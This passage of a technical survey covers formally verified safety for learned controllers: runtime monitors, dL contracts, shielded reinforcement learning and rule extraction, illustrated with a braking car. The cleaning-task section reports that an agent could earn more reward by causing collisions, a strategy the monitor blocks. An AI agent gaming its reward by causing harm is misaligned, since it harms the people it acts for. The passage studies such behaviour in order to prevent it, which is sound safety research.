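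Bohrer and colleagues tried the system on a small wheeled robot with a top speed of 25 cm/s. It started 75 cm from an obstacle, and one of its controllers sped up by design as the robot came close. The fallback took over about 4.6 cm from the obstacle, and the robot stopped about 2.6 cm away. To avoid constant false alarms, the model monitor checked only that the robot had enough distance left to finish the cycle at its current speed, not that it was at the exact predicted position.

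Users must still trust some parts of the chain, including the cores of two general-purpose theorem provers, the programs that solve the arithmetic, a hand-written parser, and the drivers for the sensors and motors. The untrusted controller must also be unable to overwrite the sandbox's memory.

### Noisy sensors

VeriPhy's theorem assumes that sensor readings are exact, but the robot's distance sensor could be off by 3 cm. The experimenters added a safety margin to cover this error. Mitsch and Platzer (2018), in *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*, design the monitors themselves to account for this kind of error.

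The controller and the model monitor have different tasks. The controller must choose an action that is safe for every true value compatible with the sensor reading. If the braking car measures a distance of 62 m with an error of up to 0.5 m, the controller has to assume 61.5 m, which lowers the highest permitted acceleration from about 0.75 to 0.57 m/s². The monitor only has to check whether some true values could explain the readings. A similar existence check covers imprecise actuators, such as brakes that deliver slightly more or less than the command.

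A monitor that compares only consecutive readings can miss a slow drift. Suppose another aircraft should be flying at a constant speed, and the speed sensor may be off by up to 0.1 units. The readings are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.75. Each differs from the previous one by less than 0.2, so each consecutive pair could come from a constant speed. The first reading puts the true speed between 0.4 and 0.6, and the second narrows this to between 0.5 and 0.6. The third requires a speed of at least 0.65, so no constant speed fits all three. Mitsch and Platzer's improved monitor keeps this shrinking range in memory, so it detects the drift without storing every reading. The guarantee depends on the sensor's error staying within its stated bound.

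### Envelopes that depend on exact actions

Careful rounding inside the monitor does not help if the envelope relies on an action that no machine can perform exactly, as the braking envelope does. When the car has almost no slack left, the only permitted action is braking at exactly 4 m/s². If the brakes deliver 3.99 m/s², a car at 20 m/s needs about 50.13 m to stop instead of 50 m. A car that starts braking 50.1 m from the line therefore satisfies the invariant but still crosses it.

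Teuber, Lohar and Beckert (2025), in *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels*, turn this problem into a game in dGL. Demon chooses an action from the envelope, and Angel then changes the measurement or the action by up to a fixed amount and controls the motion. The envelope is robust if Demon can still guarantee safety. They found that an envelope previously proved safe for cruise control was not robust, for the same reason as the braking envelope, and they proved a revised version both safe and robust. For the braking car, one could calculate stopping distances with 3.9 m/s² while still commanding 4 m/s². This adds about 1.3 m to the calculated stopping distance at 20 m/s, and the invariant then holds despite a braking error of up to 0.1 m/s².

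The same bound can cover rounding errors inside a neural network. For a cruise-control network with over 12,000 parameters, Teuber and colleagues first proved that the car stays safe even if the chosen acceleration is off by up to 1.0. A second tool then generated low-precision code whose total rounding error provably stays within that bound. Allowing for the error lengthened the safety proof from about two minutes to nine, and generating the code took an hour and a half. The result still assumes that the physical model is accurate.

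Exact numbers also cause difficulties for the logic. Even simple questions about hybrid systems are undecidable, and theorists often blame this on excessive precision in the models. Abou El Wafa and Platzer (2026) proved that a robust version of dL is complete for questions about which states a system can reach. This result concerns what the logic can prove and does not replace the analysis of rounding in a particular controller.

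### When a monitor fails

One of the two main monitors checks each action before it takes effect, so the fallback controller can replace a rejected action and the guarantee still holds. The other, the model monitor, checks motion that has already happened. A failure there shows that the proof no longer applies, but detecting it does not restore safety.

On the wet road, for example, the car begins full braking 62 m from the line at 20 m/s. Half a second later, its speed of 18.5 m/s shows that the brakes are weak. The car is then 52.4 m from the line and needs 57 m to stop, so no fallback can stop it in time. Mitsch and Platzer prove a recovery theorem for model violations, but it assumes that the fallback can step in at the moment the violation begins. When the model monitor fails, VeriPhy leaves its control loop and returns control to the user's code, which can attempt an emergency response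 without any guarantee. It is safer to include weak brakes in the model from the beginning, but the car must then leave room for the wet-road stopping distance of 67 m even on dry roads.

Frequent intervention can make the ride unpleasant for passengers even when it keeps the car safe. Suppose a car starts 62 m from the line at 20 m/s, and its badly trained network requests full acceleration in every cycle. The monitor rejects the first three requests, and the car brakes fully for 1.5 s. The monitor accepts the fourth, and the car accelerates for half a second. The car then brakes fully until it stops just over a metre short of the line.

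Mitsch calls extensive interference from monitors and fallback controllers undesirable. One problem is that the fallback controller ignores how the network ranks actions. Prebet and colleagues point out that networks often rank several actions, and the second choice may be safe when the first is not. A shield can instead pick the highest-ranked safe action, both during training and in use. The monitor formula can also serve as a specification for the trained network, and a network proved to meet it on all relevant inputs would never trigger the controller monitor.

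## From 2018: contracts that let components be proved separately

The braking proof concerns one car, one controller and a painted line. A real vehicle also has sensors, a route planner, a learned controller and other traffic around it, and a single proof about all of them soon becomes unmanageable. Every part adds variables, which can make quantifier elimination far slower. If each of five parts picks one of two actions per cycle, the proof has to cover 2⁵ = 32 combinations. When programs run side by side, the result may also depend on the order of their steps, and two programs of five steps each can interleave in 252 ways. If the manufacturer replaces one sensor, someone has to redo the whole proof.

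Software engineers deal with this kind of growth by dividing a system into components and writing a contract for each. A contract states what a component assumes about its inputs and what it guarantees about its outputs. *Tactical Contract Composition for Hybrid System Component Verification* (Müller, Mitsch and colleagues, 2018) brought this method to dL. In this framework, an output may feed an input only if the output's guarantee implies the input's assumption. For example, an output guaranteed never to exceed 5 can feed an input assumed never to exceed 10, but not one assumed never to exceed 2. Each component needs a proof that it keeps its guarantees whenever its assumptions hold, and each connection needs a short proof of the implication.

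### The braking car in two parts

Suppose one component is a distance sensor whose reading r is within 0.5 m of the true distance e − x. The other component consists of the controller and the car's motion. Let N(v, a) be the distance the car needs if it applies acceleration a for one cycle and then brakes to a halt. The controller monitor compares this distance with e − x.

| Component | Assumes | Guarantees |
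|---|---|---|
| Distance sensor | The line is ahead of the car: e − x > 0 | −0.5 ≤ r − (e − x) ≤ 0.5 for every reading |
| Controller and car | −0.5 ≤ r − (e − x) ≤ 0.5 for every reading, a new reading in every cycle, and e − x > v²/2B at the start | e − x > 0 at all times |

The controller's guarantee still holds if, in each cycle, it either brakes fully or picks an acceleration with N(v, a) < r − 0.5. When it picks an acceleration, the bound on the sensor error gives r − 0.5 ≤ e − x, so N(v, a) < e − x. This is the guard for the true distance, so the earlier proof applies unchanged. Full braking is safe for any reading, so it needs no test.

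If the manufacturer installs a sensor accurate to 0.3 m, the new guarantee implies the old assumption, and only the sensor needs a new proof. With a sensor accurate to 0.8 m, the implication fails. At 20 m/s with a reading of 62 m, the controller may accelerate at about 0.57 m/s², after which the car needs almost 61.5 m to stop. The true distance could be 61.2 m, so the car could cross the line by 0.3 m.

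### Circular assumptions

These two contracts depend on each other. The sensor is accurate only while the line is ahead, and the controller keeps the line ahead only while the sensor is accurate. If a car has already crossed the line and is getting nonsense readings, neither component has broken its contract, because both assumptions are false. So the two contracts, taken as plain implications, do not prove that the car is safe.

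The order of events in time removes the circularity. The line is ahead at the start, so the first reading is accurate. An accurate first reading keeps the car short of the line until the second reading, which is also accurate, and so on. This induction works because each guarantee relies only on what happened earlier. It would fail for two components that each need the other's current output to compute their own. *Contract-Based Design for Hybrid Dynamical Systems and Invariance Properties* (2024) likewise checks contracts progressively in time, which makes it possible to find the point where a violation occurs.

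A single system of differential equations for a robot and a moving obstacle makes both move for the same length of time, but splitting them into separate components lets each one's equations run for a different time. The robot might drive for 0.5 s while only 0.1 s passes for the obstacle, so an obstacle approaching at 2 m/s would come only 0.2 m closer instead of 1 m. Müller and colleagues prevent this with a shared clock that components can read but not change.

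Their components share no variables except the clock and some constants, so the order in which the controllers compute makes no difference. The proof can therefore use one fixed order instead of all the interleavings, and only the motion runs in parallel.

### Joining the proofs

In this framework, a component has a discrete controller, a differential equation and an interface. The interface lists the input and output ports with their assumptions and guarantees. It also stores the previous value at each port, so a contract can limit how much a value changes. A change contract sets this limit regardless of the time between two readings, while a rate contract makes it depend on the elapsed time. Müller, Mitsch and colleagues (2016) had earlier used contracts with constant ranges, which would confine a robot and an obstacle to fixed regions.

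The main example is a remote-controlled robot. The operator's remote control sends a suggested speed d, and an obstacle moves at up to S metres per second. The obstacle's rate contract guarantees that its position changes by at most S times the elapsed time. The robot accepts the suggested speed only if the measured distance exceeds (d + S)·ε, where ε is the longest control cycle, and otherwise it stops. If d is 3 m/s, S is 2 m/s and ε is 0.5 s, the distance must exceed 2.5 m. The proof about the robot contains no equation for the obstacle and instead lets the obstacle's position jump anywhere within the contract's limit.

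If the position sensor has an error of up to Λ, the connection no longer satisfies the robot's assumption. One reading may be Λ too high and the next Λ too low, so the measured position can change by up to 2Λ more than the true position does. The engineer has to add 2Λ to the limit and adapt the robot's controller.

This works for the robot because the model lets it stop instantly, but the same contract would be too weak for the braking car. With an error of up to 0.5 m, it would allow a stationary line to appear 1 m closer at every reading. This adds up to 10 m over the five seconds the car needs to brake from 20 m/s. The braking contracts avoid this by comparing each reading with the true distance.

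Müller and colleagues proved a composition theorem stating that a combined system keeps all the guarantees of its components if they meet their rate contracts, have compatible connections and start with consistent values at the connected ports. The combined system is itself a component, so engineers can connect it to others in the same way.

The researchers implemented the theorem as a KeYmaera X tactic, so the prover's trusted core is unchanged. For each component, the tactic removes the controllers and equations that cannot affect that component's guarantees. It also replaces each incoming connection with an arbitrary value that satisfies the input assumption. The remaining formula is the one that the component's own proof already established.

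In four case studies, they compared this method with proving each whole system in a single proof. Manual steps are the proof steps a person had to supply.

| Case study | Time with components | Time for a single proof | Manual steps, components / single |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote-controlled robot | 3 min | 32 min | 0 / 0 |
| Train and radio control centre | 15 min | 255 min | 0 / 0 |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle | 12 min | 15 min | 31 / 96 |
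| Car following another car | 13 min | 9 min | 50 / 131 |

The car-following proof needed far less manual work with components, but it took longer because the original model was already small and the method added variables such as the starting time of each motion. None of these systems has more than three components, so the results are only indirect evidence about a whole vehicle. Müller and colleagues started from existing models, so they also leave open whether people find it easier to design a system in components from the beginning.

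### Messages along channels

Müller and colleagues' components exchange values at the same time, at the end of each cycle, but a camera and a brake controller may run at different rates. *Uniform Substitution for Dynamic Logic with Communicating Hybrid Programs* (Brieger, Mitsch and Platzer, 2023) uses an extension of dL in which programs run in parallel and send messages. The program ch!θ sends the value θ along the channel ch, ch?x receives a value and stores it in x, and α ∥ β runs α and β in parallel. A history variable records the channel, value and time of every message.

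In their cruise control example, a controller repeatedly picks a target speed between 0 and V and sends it to the vehicle. The vehicle sets its acceleration to the difference between the target and its current speed, divided by ε, and keeps it for at most ε seconds. If ε is 5 s and a vehicle moving at 20 m/s receives a target of 30 m/s, it accelerates at 2 m/s² and reaches 30 m/s after the full 5 s. Its speed therefore stays between 0 and V as long as every target does.

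The logic expresses contracts about messages with an extended box formula, [α]_{A,C} ψ. It means that if the incoming messages satisfy the assumption A, then the commitment C holds after every message and ψ holds after every complete run of the program α. In the cruise control, the controller's commitment is that it sends only targets between 0 and V, and the vehicle's assumption is that it receives only such targets. When two programs run together, the commitment of each, together with any assumption about the outside world, must imply the assumption of the other.

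A proof that C holds after a message may assume A only for the history before that message, which rules out circular arguments. The sensor and controller of the braking car needed the same ordering.

Proofs about parallel programs then rest on one axiom:

[α]ψ → [α ∥ β]ψ

If ψ holds after every run of α alone, it also holds when β runs in parallel, provided that three conditions are met. The two programs must not change the same variables, β must not change a variable that appears in ψ, and β must not use a channel that appears in ψ unless α takes part in that communication. Without these conditions, β could make ψ false. For example, the assignment x := y makes x equal to y, but not if a parallel program sets x to 0. Similarly, a proof that a channel has carried no message no longer holds if β sends one.

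Provers usually need separate code to check such conditions for each proof rule, and a mistake in that code could make the prover accept a false theorem. Brieger and colleagues put all the checks into uniform substitution, the single rule that replaces the placeholders in an axiom with actual programs. The same technique had reduced the trusted core from 105,000 lines in the original KeYmaera to about 2,000 in KeYmaera X. They expected the extended logic to need a core of similar size, but in 2023 they had not yet implemented it, so there are no proof times to compare with those of Müller and colleagues. Their logic also requires every component to be a hybrid program. Components written in different programming languages need a way to join proofs across logics.

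### A contract in place of the network

A learned controller can be a component like any other. The proof replaces the network with its contract and covers every action the contract permits, so, as with a control envelope, the result holds for every network that satisfies the contract.

Writing the contract takes expertise, but many systems need similar ones. In a common pattern, some quantity must stay on the safe side of a threshold. The learning agent may choose any action that keeps it there until the next decision, even if the environment reacts in the worst possible way. Take a water reservoir in which the agent sets the inflow i and a limit s on the supply to consumers. The worst reaction is that consumers draw the full supply, so for a water level h and a time T between decisions, the contract requires

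h + (i − s)T ≥ h_min.

Suppose the level is 3 m, the minimum is 2.8 m, decisions are an hour apart and the inflow raises the level by 0.1 m per hour. The agent may then allow a supply that lowers the level by at most 0.3 m per hour.

The engineer has to apply this pattern to the slack, e − x − v²/2B. Applying it to the braking car's distance from the line would be dangerous, because the contract would only keep the car short of the line for the next half second. Selvaraj and colleagues' faulty controller had the same flaw, since it left out the stopping distance.

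*Defining Contracts for Autonomous Hybrid Systems in Structured Natural Language* (Adelt, Farrell and colleagues, 2025) makes such patterns available to people who do not write dL. It adds templates to the Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool, where engineers state requirements in restricted English. The tool then helps turn these sentences into dL properties and contracts. In several case studies, the researchers derived the properties and contracts they needed. The templates reduce the risk of notation errors, but the engineer still has to choose the right requirement.

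The resulting safety proof assumes that the learned component obeys its contract. A runtime monitor can enforce this by rejecting actions that violate the contract. But a contract that permits only safe actions guarantees little about how well the system performs. In *Shielded Learning for Resilience and Performance Based on Statistical Model Checking*, Adelt, Bruch and colleagues therefore combine contracts with statistical model checking, which estimates probabilities from many simulated runs. In their case study, which includes failures and repairs, the proof covers safety and resilience, while the performance guarantee is statistical.

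Contracts based on the worst case can also be wasteful. The reservoir agent must always leave enough water for consumers to draw the full supply, even if they almost never do. The University of Münster's research project *A Systematic Approach for Provably correct Hybrid systems* (2026–2029) aims to combine component-by-component proofs with probabilities, partly because such proofs often rely on overly conservative assumptions.

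### Chaining learned policies

*Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* (Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues, 2023) already combines probabilistic guarantees, but it divides the task rather than the machine. Its algorithm, CLAPS, represents a task as a graph. Each node is a region of states, and each edge is the smaller task of getting from one region to the next while avoiding unsafe states. CLAPS trains a separate neural network for each edge it needs. The next network must be able to start in the region where the previous one finishes, so that region serves the same purpose as a compatible connection.

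With each network, CLAPS learns a certificate, a function V that assigns a non-negative number to every state. V is at most 1 in the starting region and at least λ in the unsafe region, where λ > 1. Until the system reaches its target, the expected value of V must fall by at least a fixed amount at each step. A non-negative quantity that starts at 1 or less and falls on average reaches λ with probability at most 1/λ. It also cannot keep falling forever, so the system reaches the target without entering the unsafe region with probability at least 1 − 1/λ.

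For λ = 100, this gives 99% for one network and about 95% for five in a row. Because the losses add up along the chain, Žikelić and colleagues also proved a tighter bound for each certificate. They tested a prototype in a simulated environment of nine rooms with random disturbances, where it solved complex tasks with formal guarantees. The experiments also showed that the tasks had to be divided.

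These guarantees have no time limit, unlike a statistical estimate from test runs. They require a bounded set of states and a known model of the motion, including the probabilities of the disturbances. The model advances in discrete steps, so a certificate for the braking car would cover its position at each decision but not in the half second between decisions.

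## 2018 to 2021: reinforcement learning inside proved limits

A monitor can check a finished network, but a learning agent takes many of its worst actions during training. Fulton and Platzer (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, therefore put the two ModelPlex monitors inside the training loop. Their method, Justified Speculative Control (JSC), works with any reinforcement learning algorithm and changes only which actions the agent may choose.

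### Justified Speculative Control

JSC starts from a dL model with a safety proof and the monitors derived from it. Each control cycle has three steps:

1. Evaluate the model monitor on the previous state, the last action and the current state.
2. If it is true, let the agent choose among the actions that the controller monitor accepts. If it is false, let the agent choose any action.
3. Carry out the action, observe the new state and the reward, and update the policy.

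Suppose the braking car can accelerate at 2 m/s², hold its speed or brake at 4 m/s². When it is 62 m from the line and travelling at 20 m/s, the controller monitor rejects acceleration and accepts the other two actions, which are both safe. The agent learns from the reward that holding speed for half a second gets it to the line sooner than braking immediately.

The "speculative" part is that the agent may choose any action once the model monitor fails. The proof no longer applies, so Fulton and Platzer see no reason to restrict the agent to the accepted actions. This is a poor rule for the braking car. On the wet road, the monitor fails after the first half second of weak braking, and the agent may then try full acceleration, although full braking is still its best option.

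The safety theorem states that every state the agent reaches is safe, from the first training step onward. It assumes that the dL safety formula is valid, that training starts in a state satisfying the initial condition, that the agent observes the state exactly, and that the model is accurate. The model is accurate if, whenever the agent takes an action the modelled controller allows, the real result is one the modelled motion allows. The proof is by induction over control cycles, using the loop invariant from the dL proof. Under these assumptions the model monitor never fails, so the theorem gives no guarantee about speculation. The theorem extends to the finished policy if engineers supply a fallback controller known to be safe.

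Fulton and Platzer tested JSC on a simulated car that follows another car. They trained policies using Q-learning with a table of discretized states, then ran each policy from all 12,848 starting states in which a crash was avoidable.

| Outcome after 100,000 training steps | JSC | Ordinary Q-learning |
|---|---|---|
| Crashed | 0 | 10,492 |
| Lost the car in front | 12,375 | 2,284 |
| Followed steadily | 473 | 72 |

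They conclude that the monitors also made learning more efficient, because the number of steady runs rose from 72 to 473. But the safe policy still lost the leading car from 96% of the starting states. The verified model permits this, because a follower that always increases the gap never crashes. Ordinary Q-learning was also a weak baseline, as it had barely learned the task.

In another test, the simulator had a 5% chance at each step of moving the cars two units closer together, which the model excludes. JSC then crashed from between three and seven starting states, depending on the length of training, while ordinary Q-learning crashed from more than 10,000. A variant called JSCQ steers the agent back towards modelled behaviour during speculation by rewarding it for reducing the distance between what the model predicts and what happens. With disturbances in half of all steps, this lowered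 the number of crashing starting states from 41 to 34, but with rarer disturbances it made almost no difference. Fulton and colleagues later wrote that the idea seems to work for small, occasional errors but is "not a particularly principled approach".

### Shields computed from a finite game

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) arrived at a similar design from another branch of formal methods in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*. An algorithm computes their shield, so nobody has to construct a proof for each system. But the engineer must supply a finite abstraction, a simplified model with finitely many states that covers everything the real environment can do.

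One of their examples is a water tank that holds 100 litres. Between 1 and 2 litres per second flow in while a valve is open, and up to 1 litre per second flows out. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and every change of the valve must last at least three seconds. They write such requirements in linear temporal logic, where G means "always" and X means "at the next step", here one second later. The rule for closing the valve is

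G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close)).

The algorithm turns the requirements into an automaton, a finite machine that keeps track of the relevant past, such as how long the valve has been closed. It combines this automaton with the abstraction into a game in which the environment picks the next water level from those the abstraction permits, and the controller picks a valve setting. The tank's game has 602 states. The algorithm computes the winning region, the set of states from which the controller can avoid a violation forever, whatever the environment does. The winning region is the finite counterpart of the braking car's invariant.

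The shield allows an action only if it leads to the winning region whatever the environment does next. For the tank, it forbids opening the valve above 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that this interference is minimal. For every action the shield blocks, some environment that fits the abstraction could cause a violation later, no matter what the agent did.

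However, the shield is "minimal" only relative to the abstraction. Suppose an abstraction of the braking car divides distances into 5 m blocks, one of which runs from 60 to 65 m. Holding speed at 20 m/s requires more than 60 m, so the shield would have to forbid it throughout that block, even at 62 m, where the dL guard permits it. Smaller blocks make the shield forbid fewer safe actions but increase the number of states. The dL guard is a formula over real numbers and also holds for other values of A, B and T.

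Engineers can place the shield before the agent, where it supplies a list of safe actions, or after it, where it replaces unsafe choices. In the second arrangement, the agent can submit a ranking of actions, and the shield executes the highest-ranked safe one. For training, engineers can assign a rejected action either a penalty or the reward that its replacement earned. Under either rule, the trained policy may still prefer unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay on after training.

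In one of four test domains, a neural network learned to drive a car around a block. The shield took two seconds to compute. The shielded car never crashed and learned faster than the unshielded one, which was still crashing at the end of training. In the video game Seaquest, the shield prevented violations without changing the speed of learning. In a grid world with a moving opponent, only one agent found the best path. It ranked three actions and received no punishment for those the shield rejected.

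If the environment does something that the abstraction excludes, the game counts as won and the shield allows every action from then on. The shield's guarantee no longer holds, as is also the case for JSC after a model monitor check fails.

### Several models, one of them right

Engineers may not know in advance how strong the brakes are but still be able to list the possibilities. *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (Fulton and Platzer, 2019) gives the agent a set of models, each with its own safety proof and monitors. The agent may take an action only if the controller monitors of all remaining models accept it. After each step, the algorithm deletes every model whose model monitor rejects the observed motion.

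The braking car might have two possible models, one with brakes of 4 m/s² and one with brakes of 3 m/s². When the car is 78 m from the line and moving at 20 m/s, full acceleration for one cycle requires 65.4 m under the strong-brake model and 83.75 m under the weak-brake model, so the agent may not accelerate. It may hold its speed, but both models predict the same motion in that case, so this can't show which is wrong. Half a second of full braking can. If the car is then moving at 18 m/s, the weak-brake model is wrong and the algorithm deletes it. The car is now 68.5 m from the line and may accelerate, because this requires 54.4 m under the remaining model. It could not have accelerated under the deleted model, which required 69.4 m.

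Fulton and Platzer prove that the agent stays safe if one of the models is accurate and every state has an action that is safe according to all remaining models. They also prove that the algorithm never deletes the accurate model. A variant sometimes chooses actions for the information they provide. It eventually eliminates every wrong model with probability 1, provided that each wrong model can be exposed in every state by an action that is safe according to all models.

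The theorem requires the same model to stay accurate throughout. If the road starts dry and is wet a minute later, neither of the two braking models is accurate for the whole journey, so the theorem does not apply. To add models to the set, Fulton and Platzer offer updates that change a model and its proof script together. One inserts a measured value for a parameter such as braking strength. Others add a bounded disturbance or make a stationary obstacle move in a circle.

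In the car-following experiment, an unknown factor multiplied the car's acceleration and could change between episodes. Over 1,000 training episodes, the new method had no crashes, compared with 204 for JSC, and earned more reward. The simulation used discretized models and monitors that the researchers translated into Python by hand.

### Safe learning from images

JSC and the multi-model method both receive positions as numbers. *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (Hunt, Fulton and colleagues, 2020) replaces these numbers with camera-style images. A separately trained network, the object detector, finds the positions of the objects that matter for safety. The researchers trained it on many synthetic images, which they made from just one picture of each object and one background. The controller monitor checks each proposed action against the detected positions,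 and a random safe action replaces any that it rejects. The policy still receives the whole image, so it can learn about objects that the safety model leaves out, such as items to collect.

The safety theorem makes the same assumptions as JSC and also assumes that, in every image, each detected position is within a known distance ε of the true one. The guard then subtracts ε from the available distance, as in the braking example with a noisy sensor. Hunt and colleagues also prove that if the learning algorithm would converge to the best policy without the monitor, it converges to the best safe policy with the monitor.

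They compared their method with proximal policy optimization (PPO), the widely used learning algorithm they had built it on. The table gives medians over at least four training runs.

| Task | Unsafe actions, PPO / monitored | Final reward, PPO / monitored |
|---|---|---|
| Collect some objects and avoid others | 7,500 / 0 | 10.5 / 10.5 |
| Follow another car | 13,983 / 0 | 529 / 967 |
| Reach a goal among obstacles | 3,733 / 0 | 0.233 / 0.228 |
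| Clean up messes among obstacles | 3,819 / 0 | −0.25 / −0.225 |

In the cleaning task, the agent earns reward for each mess it removes. Hitting an obstacle creates new messes, so the agent can earn more reward by causing collisions. The monitor blocks this strategy regardless of how much reward it would earn.

Hunt and colleagues' assumption about the detector is hard to accept, although they call their assumptions "mild and reasonable" for most practical systems. The detector is a neural network, nobody proved its error bound, and the test images were visually simple. On a real road, glare or dirt could make the detector miss the stop line altogether, and a bound on the error of a detected position would then be useless.

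### A shield that changes during training

All these shields use limits that engineers fixed before training, apart from the deletion of wrong models. Anderson, Verma and colleagues (2020), in *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration*, argue that a fixed shield can restrict exploration unnecessarily. Their system, REVEL, updates the shield as the agent learns. At any time the policy has the form

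if every possible next state after f(s) lies in φ, then f(s), else g(s).

Here f is a neural network, g is a simple shield controller, and φ is an invariant that proves g safe. The controller g divides the states into regions with flat boundaries and applies a linear formula in each. REVEL trains f for a while with g and φ fixed. It then fits a new g that imitates the combined policy, keeping only versions that a verifier can prove safe, and computes a new φ.

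Suppose the braking car's first shield brakes at 2 m/s². It needs 100 m to stop the car from 20 m/s, so it has to take over at least 100 m before the line. If the network learns to brake harder before the shield takes over, a new shield can imitate it and brake at 4 m/s². The new shield needs only 50 m, so the network can explore states closer to the line.

Every policy produced during training is safe if the initial shield is safe and the worst-case model covers all real motion. The verifier analyzes only g. Anderson and colleagues report that leading verification tools could not verify any of their benchmark networks within half an hour, so checking the network f after every update would be impractical.

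The REVEL experiments used hand-built worst-case models for ten control tasks, each with a safety property over a limited time. Two learning algorithms without worst-case guarantees violated the safety property in eight of the ten tasks. One of them, constrained policy optimization, averaged 9,906 violations per run on a pendulum, although it was designed for safe exploration. On four tasks, REVEL performed better than it did with its initial shield left unchanged, and on two of these the difference was large. However, on eight of the tasks it spent an average of 87% of its computing time on new shields.

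Xiong and Jagannathan (2021), in *Scalable Synthesis of Verified Controllers in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, prefer to finish verification before training begins. Their shield combines many linear controllers and switches between them over time. Because building the shield does not depend on the network or its goals, the method scaled to benchmarks with over 800 dimensions. They also report that simple controllers fitted to a network often cannot be verified when the network has complex goals. Their method covers linear motion with bounded noise over a fixed number of steps, and handles nonlinear motion only through linear approximations.

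### Driving to a waypoint

Researchers have applied this kind of proof to a real military off-road vehicle. In *A Formal Safety Net for Waypoint Following in Ground Robots*, Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2019) proved safety and liveness for a robot that drives from one waypoint to the next under speed limits. In *Formally Verified Safety Net for Waypoint Navigation Neural Network Controllers*, Kopylov, Mitsch and colleagues (2021) added the requirement that the vehicle arrive with the right heading.

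With the usual coordinates, the formulas were so large that Mathematica ran for hours trying to simplify them. Kopylov and colleagues instead described the vehicle by two points, l and r, one minimum turning radius to its left and right. The vehicle has reached the waypoint when l and r are each within 2ε of their target points, A and B. This splits the safety condition into parts that involve only two coordinates each, and the proof for the left side applies to the right by symmetry.

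They proved in KeYmaera X that safe actions keep the vehicle in a safe state, and that every safe state before the waypoint has at least one safe steering action. "Safe" here means that the waypoint remains reachable. The proof took several person-months and was at least four times as large as any earlier KeYmaera X safety proof they knew of.

The formal description also supplied the reward for training a network. At each step the agent receives

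−√(|l − A|² + |r − B|²) − λ·max(0, v − v_max),

a penalty for distance from the target and for speeding, with λ setting the weight of the second part. In a simple simulation, an early network reached over 99% of randomly chosen feasible waypoints. The real vehicle responded less promptly and accurately than the simulated one, so the researchers retrained the network on a more faithful simulation. Testers found that the new controller followed the path more closely than the old software, and compared it to a student driver.

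The proved protection worked in the simple simulation but could not be used on the real vehicle, because steering takes effect instantly in the proved model. The network therefore controlled the vehicle without that protection.

Kopylov and colleagues also compared the proved conditions with the network's critic, which had learned to predict whether the vehicle would reach the waypoint. For each position of r, they mapped the share of headings from which success was possible according to the proof and according to the critic. The critic's predictions suggested that the proved region was too small. The proof excludes positions of r within a circle of radius 2R, where R is the minimum turning radius. The researchers suspect that excluding a circle of radius 2R − 2ε around a slightly different centre would be enough, which for R = 5 m shrinks the radius from 10 m to about 9.7 m. They had not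 proved this, and a critic's prediction can be wrong, but the comparison gave them a stronger theorem to try to prove.

### Confinement and hidden faults

A shield confines the agent to behaviour that engineers have already verified. How much safe behaviour it excludes depends on the proof. The braking guard is exact, so it excludes nothing that is safe in the model. The first definition of a feasible waypoint classed too many of the vehicle planner's waypoints as unsafe, so Kopylov and colleagues had to relax it and repeat the proof. REVEL and the multi-model method reduce such unnecessary restrictions during training. In *Safe and Resilient Practical Waypoint-Following for Autonomous Vehicles*, Lin, Mitsch and colleagues (2021) loosen the limits during operation. Their monitor lets a vehicle temporarily leave the states that have a long-term guarantee, as long as it remains safe in the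 short term, and a fallback controller brings it back.

Alshiekh and colleagues reply that some model of which actions are unsafe is necessary, because without one nothing could block an unsafe action before the agent tries it. In the experiments, shielded agents also usually earned about as much reward as unshielded ones, and sometimes more, but these were small simulated tasks chosen by the shields' designers.

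A shield can also hide a poor policy by preventing the accidents that would reveal it. One possible remedy is to penalize the agent for each rejected action, but when Fulton and colleagues tried this in an image-based system, overall performance fell and the agent did not learn to avoid unsafe states. The theory of REVEL gives another reason to keep interventions rare, since its bound on the gap between its shields and the best possible shield gets worse as interventions become more frequent. While the shield acts, the network's own choice has no effect, so the network learns little from the outcome.

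Engineers can at least detect a poor policy by counting the shield's interventions or testing the network in simulation without it. Later researchers computed graded rewards from the monitor formula, so the agent could learn how close it was to the limit.

### Shielding in 2025 and 2026

Shielding is now an established method with its own literature. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) reviews its guarantees and drawbacks in *Communications of the ACM*, a general computer science magazine. The magazine's summary describes shielding as principled and effective, even during training.

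*Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Corsi and colleagues, 2025) extends the original finite shield design to continuous states and actions. The main difficulty is ensuring that the shield can find a safe action in every state, a property called realizability. Kim and colleagues prove that engineers can check this in advance, even for requirements that depend on the past, such as never driving in a loop. In a navigation task and a multi-agent simulation, their shield kept the agents safe without lowering the success rate.

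A computed shield can be as hard to understand as the network it restrains. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Rieder, Pranger and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by generating decision trees that show which actions the shield allows in a situation and why it blocks the others. In the experiments, the trees were several orders of magnitude smaller than the shield.

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses the dependence on an accurate model. It covers environments whose transition probabilities are uncertain, and considers every way an adversary could set them. The environment may have infinitely many states, but the shield comes from a finite abstraction. The paper's requirements have the form "φ holds with probability at least 1 − p", so they allow some violations whenever p is above zero, whereas a dL safety theorem allows none.

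## 2019 to 2022: describing a trained network by rules

Engineers usually write a control envelope before training, but the trained network may use only a small part of it or, in a few states, act outside it. If engineers could extract rules from the trained network, they could give the theorem prover a description of the controller that will drive the car.

Mitsch writes such a description as a control envelope, ⋃ᵢ (?Pᵢ(x); u := ∗; ?Qᵢ(x, u)). Each condition Pᵢ covers some situations x, and Qᵢ limits the actions u the network can choose in them. For the braking car, P₁ might be "the line is less than 55 m away" and Q₁ might be "brake at 3 m/s² or more".

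### How Fanoos answers a question

*Fanoos* (Bayani and Mitsch, 2020) presents a program that answers questions about a trained network. A user can ask "what do you do when" and name a situation to get the possible outputs, or ask "when do you" and name an output to get the situations that might produce it. Someone must first supply a range for every input and a list of named conditions, such as "speed high", each defined by a formula.

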